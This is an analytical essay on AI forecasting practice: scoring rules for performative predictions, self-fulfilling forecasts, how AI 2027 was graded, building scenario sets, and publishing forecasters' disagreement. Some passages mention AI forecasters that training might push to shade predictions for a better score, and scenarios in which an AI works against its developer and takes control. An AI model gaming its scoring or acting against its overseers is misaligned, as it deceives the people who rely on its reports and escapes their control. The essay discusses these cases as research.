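Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use a different test of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a prediction honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches the forecaster's beliefs once she has published it. They prove that when the response to a forecast varies smoothly, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, whichever proper scoring rule the forecaster faces.

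They also put a limit on how far the best-scoring report can be from the resulting chance. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap is at most the report's distance from 50% multiplied by the number of points the chance moves for each point of published probability. The table applies the Brier score to the milestone that has a 20% chance if the forecaster publishes 0%, with four strengths of response to the forecast.

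| Change in the chance for each point of published probability | Consistent forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Chance after the best-scoring forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.30 | 15.4% | 21.9% | 13.4% |
| −0.05 | 19.0% | 20.5% | 19.0% |
| +0.05 | 21.1% | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| +0.30 | 28.6% | 12.5% | 23.8% |

If the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast, the forecaster is tempted to shade her forecast by a point or two, which hardly matters, but if the response is strong, she would report less than half of the consistent figure. Even then, her expected score improves only from 0.204 to 0.194, and a human forecaster with a reputation for frankness might well not bother. Oesterheld and colleagues were thinking mainly of AI systems that developers train to make predictions, and training might reinforce behavior that gives even a small advantage.

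A forecast can also score well when the outcome is bad. In one example, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a newspaper that cared only about its score would have no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run less likely.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, but the rewards become extremely uneven. An expert might gain or lose millions of dollars on a forecast near two-thirds but only cents on one near a half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee to keep the best report that close to a fixed point.

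Forecasters have less incentive to steer the outcome in a market with many small traders. None of them can move the price much, so each does best by taking the effect of the published price as given. The price then ends up near a fixed point, where it matches the probability of the outcome after people have reacted to it. Metaculus probably has some of this protection because most users barely affect the pooled forecast, but a well-known forecaster with a personal following has none.

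### Accurate forecasts that hide mistakes

A forecaster's good record can mislead people even if she never thinks about her score. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling forecasts produce "errors without error signals". People look for the reason when a prediction fails but seldom when it comes true, even if it came true only because they acted on it.

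Their main example is a police force that uses software to predict where crime will be high. A bug that nobody has noticed makes the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime because more of them are there to see it. The predictions look good, so she trusts the software more. A second captain uses the predictions only to share out difficult shifts fairly, without changing how many officers each area gets. She soon notices that they don't match the crime figures. The first captain's check against the figures is worthless because her extra officers changed them.

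King and Mertens describe two ways the mistake can grow. In a credibility feedback loop, apparent success makes people rely more on the next prediction. In an outcome feedback loop, new predictions use data that earlier predictions influenced. AI forecasts could suffer from both. If a forecast of rapid growth in computing power leads investors to buy more chips, the resulting growth makes the forecaster look skilful, and the next forecast extends a trend that the last one helped create.

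But random predictions of AI progress would not come true as easily as random predictions of crime. Extra police will find some crime to record in most neighbourhoods, but extra investment can't guarantee that a model will be able to do a scientist's job by next year. Forecasts of technical capability can therefore still be proved wrong publicly, and many are. King and Mertens's argument is much stronger for company valuations, which depend directly on what investors expect.

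They also distinguish between changing an outcome and changing how somebody measures it. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may teach her better, or may just mark her essay more generously. Forecasters who grade their own predictions may be generous in the same way, especially when a prediction describes future AI only vaguely.

### Warnings that people heed

King and Mertens add a third captain, who sends officers away from the predicted places to spare them stress. Crime figures there fall and the predictions look wrong, which at least prompts her to ask why. A warning that people heed also looks wrong afterwards, but the forecaster can readily explain this by saying that the danger was real and somebody averted it.

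Suppose a group gives a 60% chance that AI agents will cause a major bank failure by 2030 unless regulators restrict them. Regulators then restrict them, and no bank fails. Giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.36 would be unfair, because the group predicted only what would happen without restrictions. But a group that had invented the danger could just as easily claim that its warning worked.

The lack of bank failures is only weak evidence about whether the danger was real. If it was real and the restrictions cut the risk of a failure to 5%, there was a 95% chance that no bank would fail, compared with 100% if there was never any danger. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability that the danger was real at about 49%.

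The group can make its explanation testable by saying in advance how the danger would develop. Suppose it had said that smaller accidents had an 80% chance of happening before the restrictions took effect if the danger was real, and a 10% chance if it was not. If the accidents happened, the same reader should now put the probability that the danger was real at about 88%. If they did not, she should put it at about 17%, and the claim that the danger was averted becomes a weak defense of the forecast.

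The AI Futures Project will need a test like this, because its forecasts now assume that nobody slows AI down, and people will always be able to find something that slowed it. The project could say in advance how large a delay would excuse a missed date, such as a law halting the leading company's training runs for six months.

### Keeping a record that others can check

Five routines make it harder for forecasters to benefit from their own influence, or to explain away their failures:

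1. Keep a dated archive of every forecast, including the definitions and assumptions in force at the time. When the AI Futures Project settled what its forecasts assumed, it edited its supplementary documents and announced the change. Anyone grading an earlier forecast needs the earlier wording too.
2. Make intermediate predictions that readers can hardly affect, such as a technical result due in a few weeks. A forecaster can also leave a sealed prediction with somebody else until the date has passed. It is no use to readers in the meantime, but it can't have influenced them.
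3. State the mechanism in advance: who might react to the forecast, what they would do, and what evidence they would leave.
4. Log known uses of the forecast. An entry for Kokotajlo's Senate testimony would name the subcommittee, which covers disaster management, the forecasts he presented, and anything senators later did because of them.
5. Ask outsiders to grade the results, and agree the rules with them before the results come in.

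The State of AI Report, an annual review from outside the eight bodies, shows what an archive can look like. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. But the predictions were made without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether 48% is impressive, as it would be if each had a one-in-four chance, or poor, as it would be if they were near certainties.

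*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an example of outside grading. It judges a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so a reader who suspects bias can later check whether the grader keeps to those conditions.

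### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as a pace, where 100% means that a quantity moved as fast as predicted and 50% means half as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the overall pace at roughly 65%. The table gives some of the results, with a judgement of how the scenario's readers could have affected each one.

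| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened | Scope for readers to affect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Very little in so few months |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Little, since customers pay for working products |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Considerable, since it depends on investors' expectations |
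| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | Little |

The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the writers averaged within categories first to keep that category from dominating. Averaging the 15 directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. METR's measure of task length moved at 104% of the pace of one central path from the project's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the project's published graph, which contained an error.

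Another mark was low because the writers had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. After they corrected this, their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders had to explain that an 80% score combined revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with valuation, which was behind.

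The writers chose the method that gave 65% over one that gave 75%, which is some evidence that they weren't trying to flatter themselves. They graded the scenario's qualitative predictions more leniently, judging most of them to be on pace, including a description of how companies train models that they admitted was already true when they published it. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

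Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. They had also changed what they were grading, so the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. They dropped the predictions for mid-2025 test scores, which had gone badly, and those for late-2025 computing power, which had mostly gone well. They also conceded that the scenario was wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026.

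Neither post considers whether *AI 2027* influenced the results. Its effect in 2025 was probably small. The scenario came out in April, and the valuation, which its readers could most easily have raised, reached the predicted level late. The largest error in the August grading concerned how much the public cares about AI. The survey the project had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although the writers think AI has become more prominent and wonder whether they picked the wrong measure. If the scenario did make the public pay more attention to AI, the effect did not appear in that survey.

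Influence will matter more in later gradings, because the project uses the grades to make new forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that at 65% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in 2028. By August, the 75% figure implied mid-2027, and he moved his own forecast one month earlier because of it. If investors who believed *AI 2027* ever speed up the quantities it tracks, the project will count the result as evidence that AI is arriving sooner. This is the outcome feedback loop that King and Mertens describe, and adding a column for influence like the one in the table would be an easy precaution.

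### Which bodies grade forecasts

The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and has also helped grade other people's predictions, which provides a comparison for the scenario. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, compares the answers to AI Digest's 2025 survey with what happened. Respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* also overestimated the SWE-bench score, but its revenue forecast was more accurate than the survey's.

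Metaculus's public forecasting records provide continuous grading. METR's trend lines would also be easy to grade, since each one implies a result for the next model. AI companies' forecasts are the hardest to grade fairly because they may simply be plans. To show foresight, a company would have to give the grader its planned spending when it submits its forecast.

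## Publishing several scenarios

Readers can't learn from a probability alone, even an accurate one, how an outcome would come about or who could prevent it. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, the other 70% might consist mostly of futures in which the technology stalls, or investors lose patience, or governments step in. A minister would prepare differently for each, but she can't tell from the number which to expect. A scenario can show her how one event would lead to another. Two scenarios that diverge at a vote or a product launch can also show her a decision that matters.

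Several scenarios should also weaken the impression that the future is fixed, which was Huang's main complaint about *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo agrees. He told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview on jasmi.news, that people who had a tree of different scenarios would not have an illusion of certainty. But the scenarios have to differ on important points, such as timing, because ten stories that all reach superintelligence by 2028 could make that date look more certain than one story does.

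A set of scenarios can also serve as a set of conditional forecasts, as the COVID-19 hub's did. The scenarios can also differ in things that nobody decides, and many sets contain no probabilities.

### How to build a set

CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote for policymakers. CFG describes its method in unusual detail:

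1. Choose the drivers. CFG listed 25 developments that could change major policy or investment decisions, and cut them to nine. It dropped those that mostly act through others, such as a recession that starves AI companies of money, and those that mostly follow from others, such as job losses.
2. Vary them. Each driver became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents will be able to speed up AI research at least threefold. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.
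3. Check consistency. CFG looked at pairs and triplets of answers, and discarded combinations that it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.
4. Group the rest. CFG first arrived at ten storylines. After comments from 20 outside experts, it published five scenarios with two endings each.
5. Decide whether to attach probabilities. CFG considered it and chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, rather than which was likeliest.

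The consistency check removes many combinations, and not only contradictory ones. A rule against one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512. One of CFG's rules excludes an all-out race between America and China unless AI can already speed up research. Another excludes scenarios in which powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says it excluded these because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the harmless version is unlikely.

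Under a third rule, no developer can be a year ahead of all its competitors while America's lead over China is less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. As CFG defines these conditions, a Chinese developer that was a year ahead would meet both, so the rule excludes a clear Chinese lead. Readers who treated the five scenarios as the full range of plausible futures would miss all these cases, but they can at least find the gaps because CFG published its rules.

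The "Plateau" scenario shows what a story can add to a probability. AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company, "FrontierAI", risks a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash, and people spend the next few years getting used to cheap, useful tools. In the other, the training run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and by early 2028 small companies and local governments face repeated automated attacks.

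Nobody can choose whether a training run works, so a minister can use that fork only to decide what to prepare for. But the second ending also includes choices: the rival decides to release its model, governments decline to restrict such releases, and hardly anyone acts on the rival's warning to improve security. A probability alone, such as a 20% chance that AI reaches a plateau, would leave out these choices.

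Scenarios can also go out of date quickly. CFG stopped adding events in April 2025, and the agents in "Plateau" still lose track of long tasks in 2026. Yet even METR's lower estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, published that year, was 11 hours.

### Why the most likely story is probably wrong

After *AI 2027* came out, a writer called Yitzi published an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that this could happen and explained why its own story had no such shocks. If a crash, a war and public unrest each have a 30% chance, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will leave out all three, even though at least one will probably happen.

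If the three are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%, so the chance of at least one is 65.7%.

| Disruptions | Possible stories | Chance of each story | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| One | 3 | 14.7% | 44.1% |
| Two | 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| Three | 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The story without disruptions is more than twice as likely as any other, but it has about a two in three chance of being wrong. Yitzi's story, which includes all three disruptions, is the least likely.

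The same arithmetic shows why the median date can be later than the most likely one. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2028 if nothing goes wrong, and a crash would delay it by one year, unrest by two and a war by three. The most likely year is 2028, with a 34.3% chance, but the chance that it arrives by the end of 2029 is only 49%, so the median is 2030. The AI Futures Project says that shocks like these are part of the reason its median date was later than its most likely date.

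The 65.7% figure is correct only if the three disruptions are independent, and they probably are not, since a war over Taiwan would almost certainly hit stock markets. If all three always happened together, the chance of any disruption would be 30%, and the uneventful story would be right 70% of the time. If no two could happen together, the chance of any disruption would be 90%. A forecaster who uses this argument should therefore say which shocks she expects to coincide.

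Rare events cause the same problem. In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the most likely event every month will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland said the AI 2027 team had tried to avoid a story that was too normal, but probably hadn't gone far enough.

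He suggested that the team could have "sampled" more strange events, drawing them at random according to their probabilities. This method works well for a set of scenarios, since a dozen stories would together contain roughly the right number of shocks. It is a poor way to write a single story, which would contain a few arbitrary surprises that Lifland expected critics to attack.

The team had set itself a different test at a workshop in 2024. The writer imagines a critic who objects that the story makes too many assumptions, and asks the critic for a change that would make the story more plausible without making it less specific. If the critic cannot think of one, the story passes. The uneventful story in the table passes easily, with a 34.3% chance of being true. A story that passes is more plausible than each of its rivals, but most readers will take "our best guess" to mean much more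 than that.

### Why detail is convincing

Every detail makes a story less likely, because one more thing has to come true. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 12% chance. Kokotajlo accepts this and told jasmi.news that the chance of events happening literally as in *AI 2027* was extremely small.

But detail can also make a story more believable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

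Professional forecasters made the same mistake at a forecasting congress in 1982. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that America and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

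*AI 2027* gives reasons for many of the events in its scenario. For example, the race between the US and China intensifies because China steals the leading American model. A reader might find this more likely than the race intensifying with no explanation, and become more confident about the race than the evidence justifies.

Writers still have good reasons to include detail. Kokotajlo's team ran war games while planning the story, and in one, the players asked their AI systems to build reliable lie detectors. Officials in the game could then check whether the other side was keeping to a treaty, and the president could test his staff's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't thought about lie detectors until then.

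However, this benefit goes mostly to the writers, and readers are most at risk of being misled. Scenario writers could reduce that risk by giving a probability beside each of a story's main claims. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in *AI 2027*. A reader who saw that figure in the margin would know to treat the goals as an example.

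### *AI 2027*'s two endings

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when a committee votes on how to respond to signs that the leading company's AI is working against it. If the company carries on, the AI eventually takes control and kills nearly everyone. If the company slows down, it switches to safer methods and keeps control. The team thought the first ending was more likely.

Lifland said the team wrote the second ending partly to show what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it. The team also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and hoped that two would appeal to more people. He said writing the good ending was instructive. The team spent a while trying to write one in which humanity survives even if making the AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but could not think of a realistic way for world politics to allow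 it.

That failure may be the most useful finding for a policymaker, because it suggests that a last-minute slowdown works only with luck under the team's assumptions. The much longer delay in *AI 2040* is the AI Futures Project's recommendation, not a third forecast.

The two endings differ in who gains control, but hardly in how quickly superintelligence arrives. When the team invited sceptics to bet against the scenario, it found that most proposed bets depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. The sceptics mainly disagreed with the part of the story that both endings share, so the second ending added little for them.

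The AI Futures Project also asked outsiders for alternatives. It offered $2,500 for a high-quality scenario and named three existing ones that would have qualified, including *A History of The Future* and *AI and Leviathan*. David Abecassis, who had commented on early drafts, wrote an alternative branch. But Kokotajlo says that when the project held a contest, only about 15 people entered and most entries were very poor.

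The size of the prize may have been part of the problem. Kokotajlo guesses that his 2021 scenario took him two months of half-time work, and that *AI 2027* occupied about five people full-time for more than half a year. A prize of $2,500 is modest for a month's work, and the writer could not be sure of winning it. He suggests that few experts write scenarios also because nobody can later criticise them for predictions they never wrote down. A larger prize would compensate writers better, and outside judges would reassure people who suspect that the project prefers scenarios resembling its own.

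### Do scenarios from one team share its assumptions?

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a slower alternative in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025). He spent three Sundays on it and published it in a fairly raw state to encourage others to do the same. In his scenario, AI companies spend the late 2020s competing for customers, whose feedback they need as training data, while China learns to make advanced chips. Coding is not fully automated until 2032.

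The story then splits according to how quickly AI improves. In the fast branch, researchers discover much more efficient algorithms, America reaches superintelligence within months, and humans lose control. In the slow branch, progress depends on robots and large numbers of users, China wins in 2035, and its government keeps control. Dean warns readers not to conclude that China is better at AI safety. He thinks slow progress both favours China and leaves more time to make AI safe.

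This departs further from *AI 2027* than the project's second ending did, because it changes the date, the winner and the technology. Dean also has a good method for choosing branches. He advises writers to tell one story for each of their 30th and 70th percentile estimates of how fast AI will improve after coding is automated. Readers then know roughly how far apart the writer thinks the branches are.

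Yet both branches lead to superintelligence through automated coding and a race between America and China. He tells other writers to keep extending trends and adding milestones until they reach full coding automation, so anyone who follows his advice will never write a scenario in which AI plateaus. The 2024 workshop's prompt was more open because it allowed participants to explain why superintelligence would not exist by 2074.

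One team can therefore produce scenarios that differ in many ways and still share the assumption that matters most. A simple remedy is to list the assumptions that all the scenarios share, then ask someone who rejects the most important one to write another scenario.

Scenarios from different organisations can also share contributors and forecasts. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland about its scenarios, and used the computing forecasts from *AI 2027* to help set upper limits for its own. It also received comments from Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who went on to write scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Comments don't imply agreement, and CFG's "Plateau" looks nothing like *AI 2027*. But when scenarios from these groups all describe fast AI research and rivalry with China, they don't count as independent evidence for either.

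### Four futures for 2030

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios using evidence available up to October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopts the same four scenarios, in collaboration with the OECD.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
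| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, but mostly not at physical work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

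The range is much wider than in *AI 2027* or Dean's story, and resembles that in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which groups five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants, in which some abilities lag or pull ahead. In "Forgetful AI", for instance, systems become creative and reason well but cannot learn lasting lessons on the job. Such variants are useful because a single date for AGI encourages people to imagine every ability arriving at once.

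The comparison with Moore's law is odd, because chipmakers adopted the law as a target. AI progress could likewise continue partly because companies planned for it. Hobbs and colleagues list technical progress, investment, public adoption and policy among the possible causes, but don't mention that expectations might drive them.

The fastest of the four scenarios depends on a stronger assumption than its place beside the others suggests. The length of software task that AI can complete half the time has been doubling about every seven months. For "progress continues", Hobbs and colleagues keep the doubling rate constant, which brings the length to 24 days by mid-2030. For "progress accelerates", they make each doubling 10% faster than the last. If that means each takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so the curve reaches infinity in under six years.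 The AI Futures Project used a similar kind of trend in its 2025 timelines forecast, and a critic complained that it would predict AGI within a few years even if the starting system were extremely weak.

The OECD's scenarios are good for testing a plan against a wide range of futures, but they do less to show where people could change course, which is what the critics ask for. They mostly describe breakthroughs, shortages and investment trends, and include few decisions by specific people or organizations. CFG's scenarios show these turning points better because they describe companies and governments making choices.

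Of the eight bodies, the AI Futures Project and the International AI Safety Report clearly publish more than one scenario. AI Impacts ran a workshop where participants wrote short accounts of the future, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario grew out of it. Metaculus has hosted questions about milestones in two scenarios that another group wrote, which is an easy way to attach probabilities to someone else's scenario. The other organisations mainly publish measurements, survey results and, in the companies' case, essays and policy papers. Even a forecaster who publishes only a trend line could add a short account of what would make the trend change.

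### The case against leaving out probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios because the future of AI is so uncertain. They say the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. But a scenario can be hard to rule out whether its chance is 5% or 60%. Readers who see four scenarios without probabilities may assume that each has a 25% chance, or that the outcome will fall somewhere in the middle.

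Rough probabilities for something close to the fastest scenario already existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting all kinds of events. Suppose a government could spend £10 million on an emergency plan that would save £100 million, but only if progress accelerated this much. The plan is worth funding if the chance is above 10%, which is true on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. Unless a plan is worth its cost in all four scenarios, which is rare, the government cannot make this kind of decision from a list of plausible scenarios without probabilities.

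When a scenario is published without a probability, people can mistake it for a forecast. This happened in climate science with RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions rise very steeply until 2100. Its designers based it on the upper end of published projections that assumed no climate policy, but many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual". The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that the scenario required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. It led to about 5°C of warming, whereas the policies then in force were expected to lead to about 3°C. They wanted researchers to say how likely their scenarios were, and warned that exaggerating the likelihood of the worst one could make people give up.

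Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that it matched total emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%, and argued that it was still the best guide to emissions through mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on how Schwalm and his colleagues had treated land-use emissions, and that the scenario's fossil fuel emissions were too high.

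The defenders reasonably argued for using RCP8.5 to study severe warming, since planners need to know about bad outcomes even if they are unlikely. But this doesn't justify calling it business as usual, and a match with 15 years of emissions is weak evidence about coal use in 2090. Hausfather and Peters were right that forecasters should state how likely a scenario is, because otherwise its users will make their own assumptions about its likelihood.

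People who build emissions scenarios have a better argument for leaving out probabilities, which is that emissions depend on policy, and policy may respond to the scenarios. AI forecasters can answer that objection with conditional forecasts. They should also attach each probability to a broad class of futures, such as "progress stalls", and present the detailed story as one example, because the probability of the story itself would be too small to be useful.

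Northgate Forecasts, the invented group, could turn its work on bank complaints into a set of three:

| Scenario | Chance | Decision to watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators require human review by the end of 2027 | 20% | How strictly regulators define "review" |
| No such rule, and AI agents settle most complaints by the end of 2029 | 32% | Whether banks keep enough trained staff to take over if the agents fail |
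| No such rule, and people still handle most complaints | 48% | Whether banks go on paying for agents that disappoint them |

The three chances add up to 100%, so readers can see that the scenarios cover every outcome. They are also consistent with the 35% that Northgate published earlier. Agents have a 15% chance of settling most complaints even under the rule, which adds three points to the 32%. A page of narrative could accompany each row.

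## Publishing disagreement among forecasters

Suppose Northgate Forecasts, the invented group, got its 35% forecast about AI agents and bank complaints by averaging the forecasts of an 11-person panel. Five panelists expect customers to insist on talking to a person, and put the chance at 5%. The other six think customers won't mind dealing with an AI agent, and put it at 60%. The average is 35%, but nobody on the panel thinks that is the right figure.

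The median is no better. It is 60%, the sixth of the 11 forecasts in order of size, but it would fall to 5% if one forecaster moved from the high group to the low group.

The main advantage of an average is accuracy. Under the Brier score, an average forecast always does better than the panel's members do on average, by a margin equal to the variance of their forecasts, which is 0.075 here. If agents do settle most complaints, the average scores 0.423 and the members score 0.498 on average. A bank that needs a single number should therefore probably use 35%. But a bank that also wants to know what to watch needs to know how the forecast depends on customers' reactions, because a trial that showed those reactions would move it most of the way to 5% or 60%.

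### Forms of published dissent

A forecaster can publish disagreement in several ways, which work best together:

- Full distributions. A chart of all 11 forecasts would show the two clusters at once, though not the reason for them.
- Named individual forecasts. Readers can look up each person's record and stakes, but some people will stay close to the crowd if their name is attached.
- Written reasons. Northgate's would reveal that the argument is about customers, not about AI.
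- Minority statements. The dissenters write their own section, as a judge does who disagrees with the rest of the court.
- Replies from critics. Outsiders say what they think is wrong, and the forecaster publishes their objections with an answer.

In an older comparison of models that predict when AI will transform the economy, Epoch AI asked several people how much weight they gave each model. It published each person's weights in an appendix, so a reader who trusts one respondent can use that person's weights instead of the average.

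### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was 2028, a year later than the date he considered most likely, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030.

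The team did publish this disagreement, but in pieces.

| Where | What readers could learn |
| --- | --- |
| Title | 2027 |
| First footnote on the front page | The writers disagree, the story shows roughly their most likely date, and their median is "somewhat longer" |
| Supplementary timelines forecast | Separate estimates from Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch, but not from Kokotajlo |
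| Interviews | Kokotajlo's own date is slightly later |
| Note added on 22 November 2025 | 2027 was the most likely year at publication, and the medians were later |

Even close readers made mistakes about the forecasters' timelines. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had reviewed a draft, wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, but Kokotajlo had moved it before publication. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, somebody defended the team by quoting the footnote, then conceded that it probably did not give Kokotajlo's median. Other readers underestimated how likely the writers had thought the near date was. One wondered whether they had picked it to frighten people, and another supposed that they gave it a chance of about 10%. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the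 timeline was that short.

Kokotajlo has since had second thoughts about the title "AI 2027". When a critic complained in an online discussion that it sacrificed the writers' credibility once 2027 came, he replied that the team had chosen it after surveying its members. His own favourites were, in order, "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and he now thinks only the last would have been better. Someone objected that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence looks like. Another reader defended the published title because no alternative would have attracted as much attention. That is true, but choosing a title for the attention it attracts is also how hype works.

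Forecasters who disagree can list their medians in a line beneath the title, which has no room for them all. AI 2027 could have printed "Kokotajlo's median: 2028. Lifland's: 2030" there, which would have prevented most of the confusion. Its front page explained the writers' position in a footnote, but neither the footnote nor the note added in November gave a year for either median.

### How a critic's error reports moved the model by two years

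In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind those dates, calling it "bad". The model extrapolates METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate when AI will reach the length required of a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* addresses the criticisms one by one.

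The most serious error concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The model started with a multiplier of 1.1, meaning that AI made research 10% faster, and reached 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers (the square root of their product), which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The simulated research therefore went much too fast before the superhuman coder arrived. The mistake became visible when titotal ran the model backwards and the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down.

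Fixing that bug alone moved the median nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. These figures come from only the simpler of the project's two models, run with Lifland's assumptions.

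The team first responded in a comment under the critique, saying that the points were not strong enough to move its overall median significantly. Lifland later edited the comment to say that they might be. The project also replaced a misleading graph that its members had shared online. The graph's curve did not come from the model, and it contained a separate bug. The project then added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

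The project moved away from its critic, titotal, on the central assumption. It had given a 45% chance to faster-than-exponential growth in task length, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. In response, titotal drew several curves that fitted the past data about equally well but put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The project liked this demonstration, but now thinks it should have given faster growth a higher chance. It argues that an AI much more capable than people could finish any task a person can, however long, and that steady doubling would never reach that point. It also expects that going from one-year to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. If an AI that capable is possible, the first argument shows that growth must speed up eventually, but not that it will do so by 2027.

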